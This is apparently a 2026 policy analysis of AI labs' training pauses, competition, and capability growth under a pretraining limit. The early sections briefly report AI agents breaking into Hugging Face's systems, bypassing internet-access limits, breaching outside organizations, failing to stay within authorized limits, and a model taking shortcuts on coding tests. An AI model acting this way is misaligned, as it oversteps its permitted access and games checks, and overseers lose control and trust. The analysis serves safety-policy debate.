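| From late September | OpenAI's training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | OpenAI |
| October | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The releases of GPT-6.1 Sol and later GPT-6.2 Sol | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected defenders | Anyone could see that the model was missing, but only OpenAI had the test results |
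| November to January | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research, and the releases of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (to everyone), Hydrogen and Neon | Anthropic |

### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents, including one in July in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, it began rolling out its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers.

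The September pause was wider. OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead connected the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

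A few days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits. OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Sol, from another line of models. By November 18, GPT-6.2 Sol was already among the models Google compared with its own, according to Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ*. OpenAI therefore released at least two new models in the months when it withheld its strongest one.

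Anthropic's models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It released Fable 5.1 the day after this disclosure.

These pauses are weak evidence about racing pressure. A company whose agents keep getting out has a reason to stop that is unrelated to its rivals, because continuing might cause another break-in, a lawsuit or a new law. The pauses do show that a leading developer will accept a delay of some weeks right after an incident. Only Anthropic's two other pauses help answer the harder question of whether it would accept one as a precaution.

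### Pauses in advance

According to the technology blog Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic delayed the model's release but could still use it for its own work, and it kept selling other models, including Opus 4.7 by May. Despite the limited release, an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

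The delay that Amodei announced on November 30 affected an earlier stage of development. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide, so it postponed the start of pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported for Axios that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic may extend the delay.

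During the pause, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of people from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. It has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters, which makes the weights harder to steal. Amodei concedes in a note that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay, but by no means all of it.

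Along with the delay, Anthropic put new frontier models on hold for general release until it gets better at detecting misuse. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it also will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable, though safety work is exempt.

The delay did not affect models that Anthropic had already pretrained. The company released Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the month the postponed run would have started. Fable 5.2 had been on sale for three weeks when Amodei announced the hold on general releases.

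### Google's autumn

Google made no comparable announcement and released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks. Press reports date the first, Argon, to October 1, but ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Its Latest Powerful And Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model* (2026) puts its launch only two weeks before Carbon's, so most customers may not have had access until mid-October.

Google next announced Gemini 4 Carbon, its strongest model, on October 28 and gave it first to a select group of cybersecurity professionals, according to its own page *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). It opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Hydrogen, a fast and cheap model for everyday tasks, followed on November 12 (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, 2026). The fourth model, Neon, came on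 November 18 and sits between Carbon and Hydrogen. It replaced Argon, which was less than two months old, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

The scores changed just as quickly. Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in late October with 59 points. Three weeks later, Neon scored 61 and came third, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Unless Artificial Analysis rescaled the index in between, October's winning score would not have earned third place in November. Anthropic's next pretraining run was on hold for most of that time, and the pause had no visible effect on the pace.

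Google competed on price as well. Carbon became generally available one day after Fable 5.2 and cost about a quarter as much per token as Fable 5.2 and a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra, according to Monitorul de Galati's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon, cel mai puternic model AI al companiei*. The discount was due to end at the end of November, when Google planned to double the price. Google advertised that Neon cost 32 percent less per task than Carbon. Artificial Analysis put the saving at about 17 percent and called the gain small.

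The dates don't fit very well with the idea that Google was exploiting its rivals' restraint. 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reports that Google was already at work on its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" in July, before any of the pauses except the one on Mythos. The low introductory price began with Argon. Anthropic first disclosed its delay on October 26, two days before Google announced Carbon, which is too short a time to prepare a frontier model. Google could have brought some dates forward after OpenAI's September pause, but it already had good reason to hurry because it had missed its own June target for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

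The release dates also don't show that Google cut its safety work. Google gave cyber defenders access to Carbon 13 days before its general release and planned to use their feedback to adjust its safeguards. For Neon, it published a long list of safety results. On Google's coding test, Neon took shortcuts on 2.45 percent of tasks, the lowest rate of any Gemini 4 model. Google ran these tests itself and didn't say in the announcement how long they took. Neon's release was six days apart from Hydrogen's and eight days apart from Carbon's general release, but a company can test several models at once.

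### What rivals said

OpenAI came closest to replying. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a statement proposing limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier company to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches criticizes the statement for lacking a numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. OpenAI did not offer to follow Anthropic in postponing a training run, and it seems nobody else did either.

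Rivals have been more willing to copy a safety practice than to match a pause. When Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Giving an evaluator an office and a badge barely slows a company, while a six-week pause might set it back considerably.

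Google's position is less clear. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps build its own successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, sets this remark beside Amodei's call for a legal speed limit on such work to suggest that Google is not slowing down. But Kilpatrick was not responding to Amodei's essay, which came out two months later.

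### What the companies say it cost

Anthropic told its investors about the delay before it told the public. According to Tech Trenches, the company disclosed in its prospectus, the document it must file before selling shares, that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new frontier base model "for more than a month". The disclosure appeared in the risk factors section, which also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Companies use that section to list harms that might never happen, so the warning is not evidence that the delay reduced revenue, but it does show that Anthropic considered the possibility serious enough to disclose.

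The delay did not put investors off. Anthropic listed on November 19, 24 days after filing the prospectus, and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a first share sale. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the day of Amodei's essay. The blogger at Tech Trenches doesn't attribute the rise to the essay, because the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forces some funds to buy. He concludes only that investors did not count the six-week delay against the company. Investors may care more about the products on sale this year, none of which the delay held up.

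In September, OpenAI said it would not go public this year while it continued its safety efforts, according to ABC News. On paper, that is a larger sacrifice than any training delay, but after a string of break-ins the company might have had trouble selling shares anyway.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. On his figures, six weeks is between a ninth and a quarter of the lead over China. It is two thirds of that lead if Raschka's figure of 64 days for Moonshot to match Fable 5.1 is a better guide. In the takeoff model described earlier, six weeks matters little. A company that falls that far behind two evenly matched rivals sees its chance of winning the prize drop from 33 percent to about 31. However, the model relies on a guess about how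 much being early matters.

Amodei made a different estimate in September, when writing about a speed limit that the United States and its adversaries would both accept. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". The two statements are compatible because neither side loses its place when both delay, whereas Anthropic loses whatever ground its rivals gain during its own delay.

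### Who could check

The main objection at Tech Trenches is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic wrote both the plan and the account of the delay, and it will decide when its security and alignment are good enough to begin. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

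One commenter on StanislavKrym's post had a similar worry, asking whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and be spending the time on post-training "as part of a natural cycle". Another answered that a company faking a pause so publicly would invite a whistleblower. A whistleblower could expose a run that Anthropic started in secret, but would have nothing to expose if Anthropic had delayed a run that was going to be late anyway. Big training runs get delayed for many reasons, such as late chips or a bug in the data. A company already behind schedule could call the delay a safety measure, and nobody could prove it was lying.

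The 14-day rule is even harder to check. Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research, and much work could count as either. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could make that judgment. But Tech Trenches notes that he does not say whether anyone logs which jobs use the new model, and quotes his remark that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

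METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Since the prospectus of October 26 calls the decision to delay recent, they were probably there when Anthropic made it, and could have seen the old schedule. But their November 5 report was about the speed of progress. They estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed (the increase could be as small as 1.3-fold or as large as threefold), and that around 80 percent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also can't be used to isolate the effect of the August pause, because it covers the months before the pause too.

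Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks that giving evaluators access was an excellent commitment but that it has not fully held up in practice. Companies are letting evaluators in with less access than an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property. A company would want to hide its training schedule from rivals, but an evaluator would need to see that schedule to confirm a delay.

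Shelved releases are the easiest pauses to verify, since anyone can tell, for example, that GPT-6.1 Astra is not for sale. But they restrain a company least, because it can keep training the model and using it internally. Outsiders can't see that training and internal use, which matter more for the next generation.

### Where the effort went

Within Anthropic, the best evidence suggests that the delay relieved racing pressure. If more than 100 people really are moving from capability work to safety, the delay came with more safety work and less of the capability work that competes with it. Under displacement, the people and chips from the postponed run would go into products instead. The November 9 releases are weak evidence of that, because Anthropic must have trained Fable 5.2 before releasing it and would probably have released it in November with or without the delay.

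The staff numbers come from Amodei, and nobody has published where the chips went. The delay may have affected fairly little computation. If SemiAnalysis's projection of 7 percent for pretraining holds for Anthropic, the great majority of its computation remained available for post-training, customers and the smaller-scale research that Amodei mentions. Anthropic would have had to find another use for some of the postponed run's chips in the meantime, but they would not have stayed idle for long because the company usually has more demand than it can supply.

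OpenAI's August pause stopped part of its post-training for two weeks, whereas Anthropic's delay applied to pretraining. SemiAnalysis expected post-training to take most of the computation. An agreement covering only pretraining would have required Anthropic's delay but allowed all the work that OpenAI stopped.

Displacement may have happened inside OpenAI, which held back its strongest new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and released two versions of Sol. If the people who would have launched Astra worked on Sol instead, the pressure to release moved to a model that may have been safer. That would be a fairly good outcome, and the one that holding back only the most dangerous models is meant to produce. But OpenAI may have planned the Sol releases all along.

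Competitors did not visibly slow down this autumn when one company did. Google, Moonshot and Z.ai all released models while OpenAI or Anthropic was holding something back, and OpenAI and Anthropic released models during each other's pauses. That doesn't mean the pauses made anyone go faster. In the takeoff model, rivals respond to one company's restraint by easing off a little, and an effect that small would not be detectable here. Six weeks of progress is worth only about 1.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Most of the models released this autumn had also finished pretraining before their makers heard about any delay, so if Anthropic's delay changes what its rivals do, the change will show in the models of 2027.

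### Why these pauses can't stand in for a common rule

A pause that binds one company until January gives its rivals no reason to slow down. Google knows that Anthropic will be back within weeks, and nobody has promised Google anything in return for waiting. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, companies go slowly because each expects the others to speed up if it does. The only promise of this kind in 2026 came from Anthropic, which pledged in June to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches said Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge because at least one rival would refuse, and so far Anthropic has not had to. The November delay has no such condition, which is probably why it happened and also why it is short.

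The companies also chose when to pause. OpenAI stopped when continuing had just proved dangerous, and Anthropic stopped when it had two new models ready to sell. Companies that choose their own timing can pause when they have little to lose, but a rule that applied to everyone at once would force some to stop at a bad time. OpenAI might lose little from a freeze in the month after a launch, while Google might lose a great deal from one in July, in the middle of its largest run. The modest losses of 2026 therefore probably understate how much a company would lose if a common rule stopped it at the worst time, and that company would be the most likely to refuse.

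On the other hand, they may overstate how much everyone else would lose from it. Amodei's six weeks are a loss largely because others are using them. If Google had also postponed its next run, Anthropic would have kept its place in the race.

Even a common rule might look like a failure at first. If every company had agreed on October 1 to start no new frontier pretraining, while still allowing post-training, Google could still have released Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, and Anthropic could still have released Fable 5.2. Scores would have kept rising and prices falling through November, as they did. Anyone judging the rule would have to wait until the companies had run out of ways to improve the models they had already pretrained, and would need to know how much those models could still improve.

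## How much capability can still grow when pretraining stops

If every company stopped pretraining new models, each could still train its existing models further, give them more computation per task, build better tools around them, and look for more efficient ways to do all of this. The more these methods can add, the longer competitors could keep improving their models under a limit on pretraining.

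### Less training than its predecessor

OpenAI's GPT-5 is a better model than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run probably used less computation, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier GPT generations each used roughly 100 times as much computation as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that, on that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining.

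Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these methods cut the pretraining needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about ten. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training matches one trained the older way with $200 million of pretraining. The estimate is rough because the data are limited and the factor varies from test to test.

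OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5 instead of a smaller model, but experiments on larger models take longer and cost more. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was in too much of a hurry to do that, partly because Anthropic's models were better at coding. So competition had pushed OpenAI toward post-training before anyone limited pretraining.

A saving like this happens once, and it applied only to the final run. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more training than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to large-scale work on pretraining as well as reinforcement learning and alignment.

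### More computation per answer

Inference computation is the easiest input to increase, because a company can let a model reason for longer without changing its weights. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates that increasing it 10-fold often improves performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pretraining computation.

Suppose that training computation at the frontier grows fivefold a year, as pretraining computation did from 2020 to 2024, and that an agreement halts this growth. A company that multiplies its inference computation by ten then makes up for

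12 × log(m) / log(5) months

of halted growth, where m is the increase in pretraining that the extra inference is worth. If m is 3.2, or half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, the answer is about 9 months. If m is 10, it is about 17. Ord's rule of thumb counts a tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining, which makes m about 5 and the answer 12 months.

The company gets this benefit only once. Offsetting another 9 to 17 months would take another tenfold increase in inference, and each answer would then cost 100 times as much as at the start. With a fixed number of chips, the company could handle only a hundredth as many tasks. It would probably save that much computation for hard problems and customers willing to pay. Users of models with downloadable weights would face the same costs, so Ord expects heavy inference to make those models less useful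 and less dangerous.

Pretraining growth has also slowed since 2024. If pretraining compute would otherwise have only doubled each year, a tenfold increase in inference would make up for 20 to 40 months of halted growth, though each of those months would have brought less progress.

Ord warns that many ways of using extra inference reach a plateau, beyond which more computation adds nothing. Extra inference helps most on long tasks and on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. The exchange rate between inference and pretraining is also less well established than its later use might suggest. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* equates 1,000 times the inference with 100 times the pretraining, which would make a tenfold increase in inference worth about 11 months. But it relies on the same two sources as before, a 2021 study of board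 games by Jones and a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson, so it does not independently confirm the rate.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AISI later gave six recent OpenAI and Anthropic models far more tokens than published tests usually allow, and let them submit many answers to each question. The last column of the table converts each gain to a common scale, assuming that scores rise by the same amount each time the budget is multiplied by the same factor.

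| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
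| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

These gains are much smaller than those in the charts Ord analyzed. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, went from about 20 to 80 percent with 100 times the inference, or 30 points per tenfold increase. Part of the difference is probably that the usual limits on some of these tests are already high. The figure for TerminalBench is especially uncertain because it is extrapolated from a budget increase of only 37 percent.

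The FrontierMath figure also rests on only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any submission was correct, even in runs where the model got no feedback on which one was right. A customer would have to pick out the right answer. But the researchers deliberately used simple methods, so a company with a product to sell might get more from the same tokens.

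Newer models usually gained more from large token budgets. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 leveled off early, while later models generally kept improving. A company that can't train its model any further would therefore also lose a way to gain more from longer reasoning. Hacking tasks left more room for gains from extra inference, since all ten models that AISI tested on its set of 71 were still improving at 50 million tokens. A restraint meant to limit cyberattacks would therefore work better if it also covered extra inference.

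### Better tools around the model

Scaffolding can raise a model's score without extra computation. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into unfamiliar games without explaining the rules or goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard test software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The first run cost $26,000 and the second $19,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the second software even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

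The 37-point gap may exaggerate how much the software helped. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that, for each level of a game, the test divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model used, then squares the result. A model that finished every level but took 26 percent more actions than the human would score 62.7 percent.

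Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, gained from similar changes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test that left the model unchanged but kept its reasoning between moves and condensed its older context. Sol scored 38.3 percent, compared with 7.8 percent on the official test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly five times as high, but OpenAI reported a tripling, so it may have used a different baseline or set of games. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings that any customer can use, but not software built for the test.

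Scaffolding can improve a model only up to a point. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 software hand-written for one game, it scored 97.1 percent on that game and 0 on an unfamiliar one. General settings like OpenAI's carry over better, but they mostly keep a model from losing work it has already done, a problem a company can fix only once. With the standard software, Astra also scored 55 points more than Sol. That is a larger gain than better software gave either model, and a company needs training to make a jump that large.

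### More reinforcement learning

A limit on pretraining alone would still let companies continue reinforcement learning. In the same charts for o1, Ord found that 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score only from about 33 to 66 percent, so a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helped about as much as a threefold increase in inference. By his conversion between inference and pretraining, that equals about six months of fivefold growth in pretraining.

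Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companies started with so little of it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase between o1 and OpenAI's later o3 would have raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. But once a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies its total training cost by 5.5. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggests that its Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might manage one or two more tenfold increases before cheap growth ended.

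The SemiAnalysis projection suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic have already used up much of the room to expand post-training by moving chips from pretraining. If post-training now takes 55 percent of their computation and pretraining takes 7 percent, moving all the pretraining chips would increase post-training by only 13 percent. At Ord's rates, that would add about as much capability as nine days of pretraining growth at fivefold a year. Chips freed by a pretraining limit would therefore add very little, and further growth would depend on new chips and better methods.

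Better reinforcement learning methods could get much more out of extra computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord estimated his slopes from a few points on a few charts. It cites another study, at a much smaller scale, in which one reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much from extra computation as GRPO, a common alternative. If companies have made a similar improvement since o3, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computation would be worth nearly a year of pretraining growth. Epoch AI also argues that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, so those gains can't be expressed as an equivalent increase in inference.

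Companies can also change how they divide a fixed computing budget for reinforcement learning among generating attempts, learning from them and judging them. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, tested different divisions by training small models on mathematics. The best division depended on model size and the kind of feedback. But for their main model, the best results under five kinds of feedback were all 70 or 71 percent, so this kind of tuning may not add much.

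### What pretraining contributes to later gains

Even with better methods, the results of reinforcement learning may depend on the model a company starts with. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small language models that play chess, because using frontier models would be too expensive.

The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on up to 52 billion tokens of human chess games. They then showed the models examples of reasoning, written as possible lines of play, and afterward trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of a solution and 0 otherwise. The researchers ran the reinforcement learning stage on models of four sizes, covering 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement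 learning.

They fitted the results with the law

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C₀)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves in one attempt, and C is the computation used for reinforcement learning. C₀ is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ operations. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in human games it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens.

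The first term, f(L), is the score a model reaches after the reference amount of reinforcement learning. It depends strongly on pretraining: pretraining loss and this score had a rank correlation of 0.99 in absolute value, where 1 is a perfect match. After a ten-thousandth as much reinforcement learning, the correlation was still 0.93. Before any reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted scores less accurately.

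The second term, g, is the number of points a model gains from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. It was larger for models with more pretraining data, and slightly larger for bigger models. More pretraining therefore both raised a model's score and let it improve faster with reinforcement learning.

If a company can't pretrain a new model, both f(L) and g stay fixed, and it can raise the score only by increasing C. Suppose each tenfold increase in C adds 10 points (an invented figure). If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every four months, a rate that Epoch AI cited in 2025, the score rises by 30 points a year. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of a company's chips, its compute can't grow much faster than the company's chip supply. If that supply grows fivefold a year, the score rises by only 7 points a year. The law therefore limits displacement, because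 a company can move all its effort into reinforcement learning and still progress more slowly each year than it did when reinforcement learning used a small share of its chips.

The gains should eventually shrink further, because the straight line in the law is only the middle of an S-shaped curve. The researchers could estimate the top of that curve only for their 20-million-parameter model, and there too the top was higher when pretraining loss was lower.

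Reinforcement learning also improved the models' reliability more than it expanded what they could do. For the larger models, it barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would solve a puzzle, and additional pretraining often raised that chance more. But on hard puzzles, it sometimes taught a model to prefer a correct move that the model had previously given a probability below 5 percent. It also made some wrong moves more likely.

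The researchers found the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematical text and then on mathematics problems, but they warn against using their numbers to predict the behavior of larger language models. Chess has exact answers and needs a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and frontier models are far larger than the ones they trained. They also used the reinforcement learning method GRPO, and a better method might make the slope steeper. The experiment is better evidence that pretraining limits later gains than of where that limit lies for a frontier model.

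### Cheaper ways to the same result

Algorithmic progress means getting the same ability from less computation. Together with better chips, it cut the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 by about a factor of four each year, according to a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that Ord cites. Epoch AI now estimates, very roughly, that the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost.

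If companies spent these savings on longer reasoning, they could use 5 to 10 times as much inference every year for the same money. By Ord's rule of thumb, that would make up for 8 to 12 months of pretraining growth each year, or most of what a pretraining limit removes.

That is probably too optimistic for a company that can't train new models. Some of the savings come from better chips and from software that runs the same weights faster, but much of the rest comes from training smaller models to imitate stronger ones (distillation) and from training models to reason more briefly. The savings also make an existing ability cheaper but may not give a company a new one. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models seem brittle and do disproportionately well on standard tests, so the measured fall in cost may overstate the real one.

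Better methods come from experiments, which a cap on final training runs would not limit. Most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to experiments, according to press reports summarized in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Companies now also use their own models for this work, and if METR is right about the resulting speed-up at Anthropic, training efficiency could improve faster than past trends suggest.

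### Three restraints and the room they leave

These gains overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, argues that recent progress has come mostly from longer reasoning, so some of the benefit of reinforcement learning is already included in the benefit of inference. The estimates below are therefore rough judgments, and they also depend on how an agreement counts post-training and inference.

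If an agreement limited only pretraining, competitors could probably keep improving their models for a year or two before the limit clearly slowed them. A tenfold increase in inference would provide as much progress as 9 to 17 months at the old rate of growth. If companies' computation quadrupled every year and reinforcement learning grew with it, reinforcement learning would add another three or four months of progress a year at Ord's rates, or about seven if newer methods are twice as good. Companies would compete over chips, training tasks for reinforcement learning, and tools. A six-month limit might barely affect test scores.

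Public models would also keep improving, as Z.ai says GLM-5.3 did through post-training alone. But if the chess law holds at larger scales, companies with the best pretrained models would gain the most from each increase in reinforcement learning, so the limit could protect their lead over developers with weaker base models.

An agreement that stopped all training would free many more chips, since pretraining and post-training together take 62 percent of the two leading American companies' computation in the SemiAnalysis projection. If those chips all went to serving customers, the companies could offer at least 2.6 times as much inference, which at Ord's rates is equivalent to about four to seven months of pretraining growth. They could use this gain almost at once, because it requires no new model, and buying more chips would let them go further until their models reached a plateau. Better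 scaffolding would add a further gain that is hard to express in months. Capability gains would therefore probably shrink within about a year, leaving companies to compete mainly on price, speed and convenience.

The designers of a ban on all training would have to decide whether to allow experiments, which often involve small training runs. If they did, companies could save up better methods and apply them all at once when the ban ended. Models released soon afterward might make up much of the lost time.

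A cap on measured capability could in principle cover every method of improvement, because it would apply whether a higher score came from pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference or tools. A company already at the cap could not improve further on whatever the test measures, and its rivals could improve only until they caught up. The best public models now trail the frontier by about four months, and they might catch up in less time than that if the frontier stopped moving.

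How much capability could still grow under a cap would depend on how evaluators ran the test. If the cap were 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would pass with the standard software and fail with the other set-up. If evaluators gave models 1 million tokens per FrontierMath problem and customers used 10 million, customers' models could score about 12 points higher than measured. Evaluators would need to test with the best available tools and token budgets well beyond normal use.

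They would also need to allow for falling prices. At Epoch AI's fastest rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two. A dangerous ability might be too expensive for attackers when evaluators first test a model but affordable later, even if no one breaks the cap.

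## Limits on one kind of competition in other fields

If pretraining were limited, AI companies could still improve their models in many other ways. How hard they would pursue those depends on how rivals behave under a common limit, which AI companies have never had. Navies, nuclear powers, tobacco companies and airlines have, some for decades. A study of biologists shows clearly how racing affects the care people take in their work, which none of those cases does.

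### Racing and care in protein research

Biologists who work out a protein's three-dimensional shape deposit it in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive to test whether scientists do worse work when they expect a rival. The archive holds objective quality scores, such as how fine a detail the X-ray data can resolve, and Hill and Stein combined three of them into one index. It also records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the finished structure, which gives a rough measure of how long the team worked.

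Nobody can observe how much competition a team feared, so Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each structure would attract and used that as a proxy, since promising proteins should draw more rivals. They based the predictions on facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein. The main sample had 16,215 structures from university and company laboratories, each the first published for its protein.

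Protein structures at the 90th percentile of promise were about 60 percent more likely to end in a race than those at the 10th. A race meant that a second team had already deposited the same protein when the first team's structure came out. Races were still uncommon, at about 6 percent for the less promising proteins and 10 percent for the more promising ones. Teams finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

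Controlling for protein size, a good predictor of quality, shrank the gap by only about a tenth, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise simply because promising proteins are harder to solve. The gap was still about half a standard deviation when Hill and Stein compared projects run by the same lead scientist.

Hill and Stein's best comparison is with structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. If promising proteins were just harder, the quality of these groups' structures should have fallen as steeply as other teams' did, but it fell much less. The difference suggests that competition cut the time spent on promising proteins by more than four months and the quality of their structures by 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein consider this a conservative estimate,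 because the genomics groups may also care a little about being first. However, the estimate depends on promising proteins being harder by the same amount for both kinds of team, and the genomics groups took on smaller, simpler proteins on average.

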